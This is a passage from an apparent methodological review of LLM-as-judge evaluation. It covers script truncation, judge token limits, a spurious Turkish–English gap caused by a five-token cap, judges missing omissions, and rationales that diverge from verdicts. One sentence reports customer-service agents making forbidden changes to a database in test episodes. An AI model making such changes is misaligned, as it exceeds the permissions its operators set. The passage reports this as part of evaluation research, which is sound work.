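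A change of provider can also turn hidden reasoning on. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) tested twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation and later retested eleven of them. In the retest, Qwen3-32B ran on a different provider's service, where it reasoned by default and used tokens on text that never appeared in the answer. Pall had to add a directive to turn the reasoning off.

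### When a script does the cutting

An evaluation script can shorten a response at any point between the answering model and the judge. Pall's first run shortened responses at two points. The scripts saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each response, depending on the script. The judging script cut the question to 600 characters, the reference answer to 300 and the response to 500 when it built its prompt.

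Pall later removed the project's undisclosed cuts to the judge's prompt and had the judge regrade the 449 items whose response or reference the cuts had shortened. The judge changed 52 verdicts, about one in nine, accepting 19 answers it had rejected and rejecting 33 it had accepted. The judge was a small model, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily right, but the changes in both directions suggest that the cuts hid faults as well as correct content.

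Stop reasons could not have revealed these cuts, because the cuts happened after the answering model had finished. Pall's first run also hadn't saved any stop reasons. The cuts were visible in the response lengths. Of 4,128 stored responses, 554 were exactly as long as the script allowed, which would rarely happen by chance. Lengths also revealed a storage fault in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, where Gemini 3 Flash's saved answers in one part of the data had a median length of 104 characters, against 1,894 for GPT-5.2.

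Sometimes the cuts make little difference. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used a judge to assess customer-service agents from transcripts of their conversations. The script kept only the first 600 characters of each tool result (the data a database returned to the agent). It also replaced the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters with a marker. The judge's prompt still described the transcript as complete.

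In a sample of 120 transcripts, 57 were over the limit. When Im reran two versions of the judge on the full text, one changed 8 verdicts and the other changed 5. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the judge gave different verdicts on about 2% of episodes even when the input stayed the same. With or without the cuts, both versions passed at least 10 of the 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database.

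The judge's own software can also shorten a prompt that exceeds the judge's context window, the most text it can process at once. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), this happened to one judge's prompts for 15 response pairs from one benchmark and 59 from another. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when the full prompt did not fit, although long examples may also be harder to judge.

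It also matters which end the script removes. *JudgeBench* (2024) included two judges with context windows of only 2,048 tokens, so it cut the start of responses to preserve the final answers. That makes sense for a mathematics problem, but a complete burn response would lose its first step, and the judge might fail it for giving only three steps.

### When the judge is right and the script is wrong

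A judge can correctly report that text is missing and still mislead the evaluator, because it cannot know what removed the text. Im documents a closely related error. In some tests, a second model had to check the evidence before the agent changed a database record. This verifier saw only a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest was still longer than 6,000 characters, the script kept only the last 8 messages.

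In the retail tests, 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters. In the episodes Im traced, the digest had lost facts such as the order's status or the customer's authentication, and the verifier rejected valid requests. The verifier's objections were reasonable given what was in the digest. Im also found shortened tool results in the packets prepared for human annotators, who could have made the same mistake if Im had not corrected them.

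*Your AI Evaluator Is Probably Blind* (Jared's AI Journey) gives an informal example with an ordinary judge, Claude Haiku. Haiku reported that all five modules of a course broke off partway, and the developers spent two days expanding them. Their script had sent Haiku only the first 3,000 bytes of each file, and the files were 13 to 21 kilobytes long. When the script sent 20,000 bytes, average scores rose from 5 to 7 out of 10. The developers had also edited the modules by then, so the higher limit may not explain the whole rise.

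Seeing the same complaint about many different responses can help an evaluator catch this error. It also helps to compare the rationale with the answering model's stop reason. If the rationale describes cut-off text but the stop reason shows a natural end, the script is the most likely cause.

### When the judge's own output is cut

If a judge reaches its own token limit before giving a verdict, the program that reads its output may have nothing to record. Arize, which makes evaluation software, tells developers who get the label "NOT_PARSABLE" to look for the stop reason "length" in their logs and raise the limit.

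Cut-off text is rare when the judge only has to write a number. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score responses from 1 to 10, with no rationale and a limit of 16 tokens. Between 0.1% and 0.8% of each judge's outputs reached the limit. The program that extracts scores failed on 0.9% to 2.6% of outputs. The causes were truncation, grades in words ("Score: high"), numbers outside the scale, and ranges such as "7–8".

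Truncation accounted for 11% to 47% of these failures, depending on the judge, but the figures aren't quite consistent. For Qwen3-14B, 47% of a 1.8% failure rate is about 0.85% of outputs, yet Xu and colleagues report that only 0.4% reached the limit. Either way, the problem was small. When they asked for reasoning before the score, they raised the limit to 512 tokens, which was enough for at least 99% of outputs.

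Judges that reason at length need a much higher token limit. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 judges that could answer directly, 11 gave a readable verdict at least 99.9% of the time with the 10-token limit. Three others always reasoned first and would have run out of tokens before reaching a verdict, so Laddha and colleagues tested them only with the higher limit.

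Cut-off text is harder to notice when the software still extracts a verdict from it than when the verdict is missing. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, one judge reached its limit while reasoning in 63.3% of 2,000 outputs, but the software still extracted a result. Presumably it picked up a provisional judgement from the unfinished reasoning. The judge might have reversed that judgement if it had continued, as some judges did in Villuri and colleagues' experiments. The researchers excluded the whole condition. Checking the stop reason would have identified the affected outputs.

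An evaluator also has to decide what to do with unreadable verdicts. Xu and colleagues excluded them, while Im counted them as fails. If a judge runs out of tokens mainly on difficult responses, excluding those cases makes the remaining set easier. Counting them as fails penalises the answering model for the judge's token limit.

### A false gap between Turkish and English

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, reports that a limit meant for a judge's verdicts also applied to the model writing the test answers. Ballı was measuring judges' biases in two languages by having them pick the correct answer from pairs in which the other answer was false. The English pairs came ready-made from HaluEval, a public benchmark. For Turkish, DeepSeek wrote both answers from short Wikipedia extracts.

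GLM, one of the three judges, chose correctly on 96% of the English items but only about 64% of 500 Turkish ones. On the same Turkish items, Gemini scored 99% and DeepSeek 85%.

The gap held up in every check Ballı tried. It had first appeared with 50 items, on which GLM scored 54%, and the larger set gave a narrow 95% interval of 60% to 68%. An earlier GLM model had also been trained mostly on Chinese and English text, which could plausibly explain the gap.

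Ballı then ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM scored 61% on 200 of DeepSeek's items and 100% on Gemini's. Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular, and made this the paper's central result.

Then Ballı read about twenty of DeepSeek's false answers and found none usable. In the full audit, 81.0% began with a conversational opening, such as the Turkish for "Of course", and broke off within a few letters. Another 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments.

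DeepSeek's answers were cut off at 5 tokens because the code that generated them shared a function with the code for judging. That limit was enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but not for an answer. Gemini's answers came through separate code with no explicit limit. Changing which model wrote the answers therefore also changed the limit, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two.

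Ballı raised the limit for answers to 300 tokens, kept the limit for verdicts at 5, and told the writer to leave out conversational openings. After that, 98.8% of DeepSeek's answers were valid, and their average length rose from about two words to 20. GLM scored 100% on a set of 80 items, and the gap disappeared.

### Why the verdicts could not reveal the fault

The fault was in the text the judge had to choose between, while statistics on verdicts describe only the judge's choices. The code cut DeepSeek's answers in the same way every time, so a larger sample repeated the fault and gave a more precise estimate of a meaningless number. A judge with poor Turkish can produce the same error rate as a judge choosing between two fragments. A majority vote of all three judges was right on 96.2% of the faulty items, so combining them would have made the fault harder to see.

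In hindsight, some of the scores were too high. If the two answers were identical in 12.2% of the pairs, a judge could get only about half of those right by guessing, so its expected accuracy would be at most about 94%. Gemini's 99% suggests that something other than content decided those pairs, perhaps a habit of choosing the first answer. But nobody could have calculated this limit without first finding the identical pairs in the text.

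Ballı emphasises that only reading the raw answers exposed the fault. None of the study's other checks did, but stop reasons should have, since almost every DeepSeek answer must have reached the limit. Ballı had already compared lengths and seen that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words, against about 45 for Gemini's, but took this as a feature of DeepSeek's writing and reasoned that very short answers would be hardest for the weakest judge. That explanation is compatible with an average of two words, but not with an answer that breaks off a few letters after "Of course".

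The fault also distorted the measurement of a real preference. Ballı tested whether judges favoured an answer with a Markdown bullet point over the same answer in plain text. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers had only one or two words, and 81% of the time when they had 16 words or more. With only the truncated answers, DeepSeek would have appeared to slightly prefer plain text.

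### The string-comparison control

In software testing, a *test oracle* is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. Ballı argues that false answers written by a model have no simple oracle, because a very short answer could be either legitimate or broken. If a program makes the false answer by applying a fixed rule to a correct one, another program can check the result.

To demonstrate this, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and wrote a program to change the first number in each. The program skipped some at random, which left 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original correctly identified all 20 failures and all 30 real changes, without a model or a human reader.

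The result was certain in advance, since an unchanged sentence is identical to its original. The fault was also easier to detect than the one in the Turkish test. The same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that repeated the correct answer, but it would have missed fragments that differed from the correct answer.

Ballı also describes a stricter check, which applies the rule to the original again and requires the result to match the altered text exactly. This would catch truncation. For example, if a program removes the fourth step from a complete burn response, an evaluator knows what text should remain and can detect any further cut before the judge sees it. However, altered answers can read less naturally than answers a model writes, and they contain only the kinds of error someone thought to program.

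## Judges that overlook missing content

A judge may overlook missing content even when no script has cut any of the response. Suppose a model writes four good steps for treating a burn but doesn't say when to see a doctor. The judge may pass the response because nothing in the text points to the missing advice.

### Why a gap is harder to find than an error

If the response had recommended putting butter on the burn, the judge could have quoted that advice and objected to it, but it can't quote advice that was left out. To notice the omission, the judge has to work out what a good answer would contain and check the response for each item. A judge that only checks the statements in the response will find four correct steps and no mistakes.

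The burn question includes its requirements, so the judge can copy them. Other requirements are implicit. A parent who asks how much of a medicine to give a child may not mention the child's weight, and the judge has to know that a safe answer depends on it. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues found that judges had trouble with under-specified answers, which are broadly correct but leave out detail the question requires.

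Listing what belongs in an answer is harder for a model than judging one item. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as requiring a double letter. The models either judged the words one at a time or listed every word that fitted. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of correct items a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The models were shown all the words in both tasks, so the gap can't come from failing to think of candidates.

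Reasoning before answering can close this gap when the rule is simple. It reduced the gap for GPT-5.1 from 0.259 to 0.008. But it did not help GPT-5.1 write tests for computer programs, where the requirements come as prose and examples. Most user questions resemble these requirements more than the double-letter rule.

In the same project's review task, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters checked answer keys with planted faults and found items that didn't belong six to seven times as often as they found missing items. A reviewer can challenge a listed item directly but has to work out the list again to find a missing one.

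### Finding deleted lines

A model can miss deletions from a text even when it has the original to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short program could do this task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%.

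Length alone does not explain the low scores. When the researchers added stray lines to the poems instead of deleting some, the three models they tested found almost all the added lines, with F1 scores near 99.5%. One of the three, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored 30.2% on deleted lines.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that deleting many lines creates longer continuous gaps, so a model can copy out the missing lines as a block. This is discouraging for evaluation, because an inadequate response often lacks just one thing.

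The researchers attribute the overall weakness to the attention mechanism that language models use to read. At each step, the model compares its current position with stored representations of the words in its input, called keys, and draws on those that match. A deleted line has no key, so the model has nothing to match. To test this explanation, the researchers put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

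That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a human reader too. Evaluators can't use markers to find omissions, since they would have to find an omission before they could mark it.

*AbsenceBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better on the same task. But the broader weakness remains, at least for images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 pictures edited to remove an essential part. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported the part as not visible in 46.9% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2%, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 70.1%. Human annotators scored 97.6%. On the unedited pictures, all nine models were correct at least 94.2% of the time.

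When the models were wrong, they more often described the absent part as clearly visible than as hard to see. They seem to have reported what such a picture normally contains. A judge may do something similar when it credits the burn response with advice about a doctor, although results on images are only indirect evidence about text.

### Added facts and removed facts

Fu and colleagues let the models compare the damaged copy with the original. A judge normally has no intact version of the response, only a question or a source that determines what the response should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in that position. The judges evaluated AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, by reading the transcript and the draft note and reporting any problems.

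The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single planted error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy, and in 202 they added or altered one. They first measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.5. In real use there is no clean note to compare against, so they also measured how often the judge, when shown one note at a time, flagged a faulty note and how often it flagged a clean one by mistake.

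The table shows three of the eight basic judges, followed by two methods that first list what the note should contain. "Support" means the judge checked whether the transcript backed up everything in the note.

| Judge | Ranking, added or altered facts | Ranking, removed facts | Notes with a removed fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
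| Support and completeness, yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, average of eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one call, with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A judge that checks only whether the claims in a note are supported will overlook a missing fact, because everything left in the note is still true. Asking the judge about completeness as well helped little, which is more worrying. It flagged many more of the notes with a removed fact, but it also flagged nearly a third of the clean ones, so it was not much better at telling the two apart.

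Fox and colleagues argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check. The two better methods ask instead about things that may be present. In the first method, one call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Later calls grade each fact's importance and check whether the note records it, and the program flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second method puts a similar procedure into a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser. This prompt worked well only when the judge could reason. Without reasoning, its ranking score on removed facts was 0.549.

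Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, giving an ordinary judge a ready-made list raised its ranking score from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list brought the score to 0.786. A judge that forms one overall impression can read a list of about 38 facts and still not notice that the note lacks one of them.

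Averaging the separate verdicts loses much of this gain. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a removed fact covered 92.9%, so no cut-off on the average separates them well. Flagging a note when any critical fact was missing caught 2.7 times as many omissions at the same false-alarm rate. In the burn example, a response with four steps but no advice about a doctor meets most of the requirements, so a judge that averages them may give it a good mark.

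The method that uses separate checks did worse than every basic judge at ranking added and altered facts, because an invented statement doesn't remove any item from the list. An evaluator who uses this method needs another judge to look for false statements.

Some of these numbers depend on the set-up. The basic judges all used the same GPT-family model without reasoning. Adding reasoning improved results for several prompts, but the gap between added and removed facts remained. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, which no basic GPT judge managed. The negative result is easier to believe because Fox works at Composo and the company's own production judge also did badly, scoring 0.518 on removed facts. The two better methods still need testing by someone else, and even the better one missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an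 omission.

Human reviewers may miss omissions and factual errors at more similar rates than model judges do. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of factual errors. The comparison with model judges is rough because the task was different.

### Omissions in a side-by-side comparison

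Pairwise comparison should make omissions easier to find, because one response can contain what the other lacks. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tests this with correct answers to questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded the short answers to a few sentences, then wrote a flawed version of each answer. For the omission items, it deleted one essential limit, such as a contraindication or an exception in some jurisdictions, and kept the text fluent. The judge saw both versions and had to pick the better one, which the prompt described as more accurate, complete and reliable.

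Most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of error in the full set, so the builders made two harder sets. The first contains items that at least one of the judges got wrong, which makes the judges look worse than they are. To avoid this bias, the builders made the second set, of 139 items, without using the judges' results. For this set, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a small, non-fatal flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the answer with the planted error.

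Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall on the independent set, with 76.3% accuracy. It picked the right answer on 80.8% of the items with an invented fact, but on only 36.7% of those with an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.3 70B did best on omissions, with 56.7%, though it ranked fifth of seven overall.

Only 30 of the 139 items are omissions, so the intervals are wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs from 23% to 52%, which includes chance, and Llama's runs from 42% to 72%. The sample is too small to establish which judge is best at finding omissions, or that stronger judges are worse at it. The rank correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy on omissions was −0.33, but that means little with only seven judges. The safer conclusion is that a good overall score does not guarantee a good score on omissions.

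Five of the seven judges scored below 40% on the omission items. If they had only missed the omissions, they should have scored close to 50%. They probably scored lower because the answer with the omission also contained extra true statements, while the other had a visible flaw. A judge that considers only the content present would prefer the fuller answer. Some of those preferences may be defensible, since people could disagree about whether a small error is better than a missing exception. The same thing can happen in ordinary evaluations when a long response covers many points but omits the important one.

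### Judges and clinicians on incomplete medical answers

Real omissions are less clear-cut than planted ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell which answers to medical questions were incomplete by clinicians' standards. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM, a medical model. Each graded with a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question.

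The AUC here measures how often complete answers score above incomplete ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. On MedExpert, a set of 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. On 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a broader medical benchmark, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. At a threshold that caught 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so using the judge as a filter would have saved them little work.

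Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information made some judges look much better. Llama's F1 for finding incomplete HealthBench answers on the three-point scale rose from 0.07 to 0.61. Most of that rise came from flagging more answers. Because 77% of the answers in the set are incomplete, a judge can achieve a high F1 by calling most of them incomplete. Llama's AUC rose much less, from 0.53 to 0.63, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

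DeLucia and colleagues excluded one result that looked far better, an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 when the judges used HealthBench's own clinician-written checklists. The correct labels for that dataset came from GPT-4.1 applying the same checklists, so the judges were partly reproducing another model's grading. The result shows that models apply a given checklist in similar ways, which is consistent with Fox and colleagues' finding that judges do better with a concrete list, but it doesn't show that the judges would agree equally well with clinicians.

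The study also compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians'. Each answer received verdicts from several judges on several scales, and in 8,725 of these verdicts the judge agreed with the clinician that the answer was incomplete. The judge's reasons included the clinician's main concern in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapped with it in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. For one question, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's concern was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reasons were missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

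The judge's complaint in that example is reasonable, and a clinician's notes don't list everything an answer could have included, so the 24.6% is not the share of sound rationales. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also assigned the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But even if the true figure were twice as high, the rationales for about half of the matching verdicts would still leave out some or all of what worried the clinician. A developer who used the rationales to improve the answers would often fix problems other than the ones the clinician raised.

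Judges that wrongly passed an incomplete answer usually showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. These misses accounted for 49% to 77% of such false passes, depending on the scale and prompt. Worked examples made the misses less common, but more judges then noticed the gap and dismissed it as unimportant.

### Judges that complain too much

Judges also make the opposite mistake of faulting answers for leaving out unnecessary content, and efforts to stop them overlooking omissions can make this worse. Across all the judges and scales in DeLucia and colleagues' study, 3,440 verdicts called an answer incomplete when the clinician did not. In 50% to 81% of these, depending on the scale and prompt, the judge objected that the answer lacked something the clinician considered optional. In others, it demanded as much detail as a doctor would want, although the answer was written for a patient.

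Fox and colleagues ran a judge on 300 clinical texts in which the only labelled errors were altered facts, with no omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well raised the share of error-free texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%, but hardly changed its AUC. An increase in reported omissions is therefore weak evidence that a new prompt helps a judge find them.

A judge can always think of something else that a response could have included. For the burn question, it might list advice on blisters, tetanus or chemical burns as missing. These are sensible topics, but the user asked for four steps and when to see a doctor. Unless the evaluator specifies how much each kind of gap matters, the judge will decide, and models don't agree on this. Fox and colleagues found that two frontier models grading the importance of the same medical details had a kappa of only 0.177, where 0 means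 chance agreement. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.662. The graders and items were different, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference.

*Beyond Omission* (2026), which compares models' answers in Bengali and English, gives a usable rule for such a rubric. The evaluator works out from the prompt which pieces of information an answer needs, and marks a piece as critical if omitting it would by itself create a material risk or defeat the task. Under this rule, the advice about a doctor is critical, and a paragraph on chemical burns isn't required.

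The same comparison found no clear difference between the languages in how often models left out critical content, but two open-weight models did clearly worse in Bengali on measures of coverage and success. Counting omissions can miss such failures because an answer can mention a required point and still get it wrong or leave it incomplete. For example, if a user asks when to see a doctor, "See a doctor if necessary" mentions a doctor but doesn't explain when a visit is necessary.

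### Text that visibly breaks off

A truncated response should be easier to catch than one that is merely incomplete. Like Fu and colleagues' marker, the broken sentence "Cover it with" shows that something is missing, but it doesn't show what. If the length limit falls at the end of a sentence, there is no visible sign that the response was cut off.

The dental-coach evaluation in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* looks like the most direct test of how judges treat truncation. Each cell in the table gives a judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, first for the 35 truncated responses and then for the other 365.

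| Judge | Following instructions | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.271 / 0.955 | 0.436 / 0.981 | 0.829 / 0.846 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.714 / 0.991 | 0.479 / 0.988 | 0.807 / 0.781 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 / 0.992 | 0.629 / 0.998 | 0.892 / 0.939 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.636 / 0.816 | 0.607 / 0.990 | 0.800 / 0.854 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 0.693 / 0.864 | 0.979 / 0.992 | 0.914 / 0.947 |

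Besides the lower scores for following instructions, four of the five judges gave the truncated responses much lower scores for relevance. Completeness scores hardly changed for any of them. GPT-6.1 Sol's rose slightly, which the evaluators counted as a failure.

The truncated responses may, however, have contained complete feedback. The limit was 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of the training examples, and nearly all the truncated responses had given their feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the limit. If the feedback was complete, a judge should give these responses low marks for relevance and normal marks for completeness, which is roughly what four of the five judges did. The clearest failure in the table is Granite's relevance score of 0.979 for responses that the other judges scored between 0.436 and 0.629.

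GPT-6.1 Sol's rise is also tiny. The judges scored in steps of 0.25, and the rise would have disappeared if GPT-6.1 Sol had scored four of the 35 responses one step lower. The evaluators give no confidence intervals for these differences. All 35 responses came from versions of one model, Qwen3 8B, and no expert had graded any of them. The comparison therefore shows that most of these judges notice runaway text, but it provides very little evidence about whether they notice a missing ending.

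Garg and Sagtani's medical questions come closer to that problem, because their limit was short enough to truncate ordinary answers. But many of the truncated responses that received full marks may have stated the right option before the cut, so they don't show the rate of false passes either. To measure that rate, an evaluator would have to cut complete responses at known points and compare the verdicts on the full and cut versions.

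### When truncation should count against a response

A judge should mark missing content separately from an abrupt ending. A response that lacks something the question required should lose marks for it, even if a length limit caused the gap. If the response contains everything required and only a closing pleasantry is cut off, the abrupt ending is at most a fault of presentation.

Whether a truncated answer should count against the model depends on where the limit came from. If a product has a fixed limit, its users receive the truncated answer, and the evaluation should count the loss. A model that fills the whole limit with an introduction has used it badly. If the evaluator chose the limit only to save money, a low score partly measures that choice, and it is better to raise the limit and generate the response again. If a script cut the text after the model had finished, the verdict should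 not count.

Telling the judge to ignore truncation is right when the criterion concerns only what the text contains. A judge can check whether the first two burn steps are accurate, or whether the response is in the right language, without seeing the end. The instruction is also right when the evaluator deliberately gives the judge an excerpt. Im's judge received shortened transcripts with a prompt that described them as complete, and a sentence explaining the cuts would have made the task fairer.

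The same instruction is dangerous when the criterion is completeness or overall quality. A judge may take "ignore truncation" to mean that it should imagine how the response would have continued. The burn response was obviously about to mention a dressing, and a judge could easily credit it with one. For such criteria, the prompt could say:

> The response may stop abruptly. List what the question requires. For each item, quote the words that supply it, or write "absent". Give no credit for anything the response seems about to say. Do not deduct marks for the abrupt ending itself, but report separately whether the text breaks off.

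This wording is untested, but it follows the method that worked best in Fox and colleagues' experiments, where the judge gave a separate verdict on each item. Because the judge reports truncation separately, the evaluator can compare that report with the stop reason and calculate results with and without the affected responses.

Those two calculations can lead to different conclusions. In the dental-coach evaluation, the judges compared Qwen3 8B with another small model, Granite 4.1 8B. When both had trained on 2,000 examples, Granite was better at following instructions and on relevance by the evaluators' rule. After the evaluators excluded truncated responses, neither difference met the rule. The first result matters to someone choosing a coach for students, because students would have to read the runaway text. A developer who could fix that text with a better stopping rule would learn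 more from the second.

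## When the rationale and the verdict come apart

A judge that overlooks the missing advice about a doctor will usually get both the rationale and the verdict wrong. But a judge can also correctly fail the burn response for a bad reason, or describe a response accurately and still give it the wrong grade.

### Four combinations

The table pairs right and wrong verdicts with sound and unsound rationales. All four examples are invented. The first three concern the truncated burn response, which should fail. The last concerns a response that includes four full steps and advice on when to see a doctor, but also recommends spreading butter on the burn. It should fail too, because butter can make a burn worse.

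| Verdict | Rationale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right (fail) | Sound | "The response breaks off in the third step, at 'Cover it with'. The fourth step and the advice about a doctor are missing." |
| Right (fail) | Unsound | "The response never tells the user to cool the burn, which is the most important step." |
| Wrong (pass) | Unsound | "The response sets out all four steps clearly and tells the user when to see a doctor." |
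| Wrong (pass) | Sound | "The response gives four steps: cool the burn, take off rings, spread butter on it and cover it loosely. It advises seeing a doctor if the burn is large or deep." |

The butter rationale is true and meets the conditions of subject, coverage and support. The only problem is that the judge lacks the information that butter is harmful.

Accuracy measures only verdicts, so a judge gets full credit for a right verdict even when its rationale is unsound. The judge in the second row gets full credit despite misreading the response, which opens by telling the user to cool the burn. The same judge may misread a complete response in the same way and fail it. Accuracy also would not show the mismatched reasons that DeLucia and colleagues found behind matching verdicts.

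A check that asks only whether the rationale supports the verdict has a different weakness. It would approve both false passes in the table.

### Coherent reasons for verdicts that people reject

Mikhailov and colleagues built PRIMEAPE to measure verdicts and rationales separately. It contains 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, with just over half of the pairs in English. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a few sentences to justify each choice. Twelve language-model judges from 2025 or earlier then compared the same pairs on the same criteria.

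The judges did not match the annotators very well. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie", so a judge can't do well by always giving the most common label. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest macro-F1, 49.4 out of 100. It was also the only judge whose accuracy, 68.8%, beat the 66.0% achievable by always giving the most common human label.

A verdict counts as "wrong" here if it differs from one annotator's choice, which another person reviewed. Judges declared ties much less often than people did. When the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that differed from the annotator's, the annotator had chosen a tie 57% of the time. Some of these verdicts may be defensible preferences, so it would not be surprising if the judges could defend them.

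The researchers identified the verdict a rationale implied using *natural language inference*, in which a model estimates whether one text implies another. They gave the model the rationale and three possible conclusions: A is better, B is better, or the two are equally good. They treated the most probable conclusion as the implied verdict. If it matched the judge's actual verdict, they counted the rationale and verdict as consistent.

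The researchers first tested the method on the annotators' own rationales. In six languages, it recovered the annotator's choice 81% to 88% of the time. In Yoruba it did so only 56% of the time, and it chose A for all 13 rationales that called Response B the best in every respect. They left Yoruba out of the results that follow.

Consistency ranged from 60.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still averaged 65.8% for verdicts that the annotators rejected. In one example, the instruction concerned the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred A for its richer detail, while Gemini preferred B because A presented general benefits of online software as features that set the tool apart from competitors. A reader who saw only Gemini's rationale would choose B, and might well agree with it.

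A rationale can score well on this measure just by stating the verdict, so the researchers removed every sentence that contained a word such as "better" or "equally". Among the rationales that still had text, consistency on the rejected verdicts fell only from 64.4% to 59.0%. But removing these sentences also made the method less reliable. In the survey example, it deleted Gemini's opening sentence, and the model then found almost no support for any conclusion and chose A by a tiny margin.

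Human readers found that judges' rationales supported wrong verdicts as clearly as right ones. Members of the research team read 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the instruction or the responses. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%, and for most of the rest they couldn't tell. When the verdict was right, they inferred it from 85%.

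On the same sample, the inference model had measured 79% consistency for right verdicts and 70% for wrong ones. The human readers found no such gap, so it probably came from the model's misreadings. The model also agreed with the readers on 95% of Gemini's rationales but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, so its ranking of judges by consistency may partly reflect how well it can interpret each judge's writing.

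### Whether asking for reasons improves the verdict

Mikhailov and colleagues also compared verdicts given with and without rationales. Asking for a rationale before each verdict raised mean macro-F1 by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own call.

Most of the gain seems to come from better formatting. Three small judges often gave no readable verdict, which counted as an error. With rationales in the single call, their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points and their macro-F1 by 7.0 points. Six of the other nine judges got worse. Among the seven judges that nearly always gave a readable verdict, asking for rationales made no difference in the single call and lowered their scores by 2.0 points in separate calls.

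The loss in separate calls was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points. Annotators called 72% of the truthfulness comparisons ties, but a judge that has to write about truthfulness alone may find a difference anyway. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The experiment used short rationales, one prompt per language and one answer per judge, so it provides little evidence about judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. An evaluator has no good reason to expect that asking for a short rationale will make verdicts more accurate. The rationale has to be useful for something else, such as finding out what the judge overlooked.

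### Influences that judges leave out

If changing one irrelevant detail changes the verdict, that detail influenced the judge, and the experimenter can then check whether the rationale mentions it. Recorded speech is convenient for this test because a program can make a clip louder without changing anything else.

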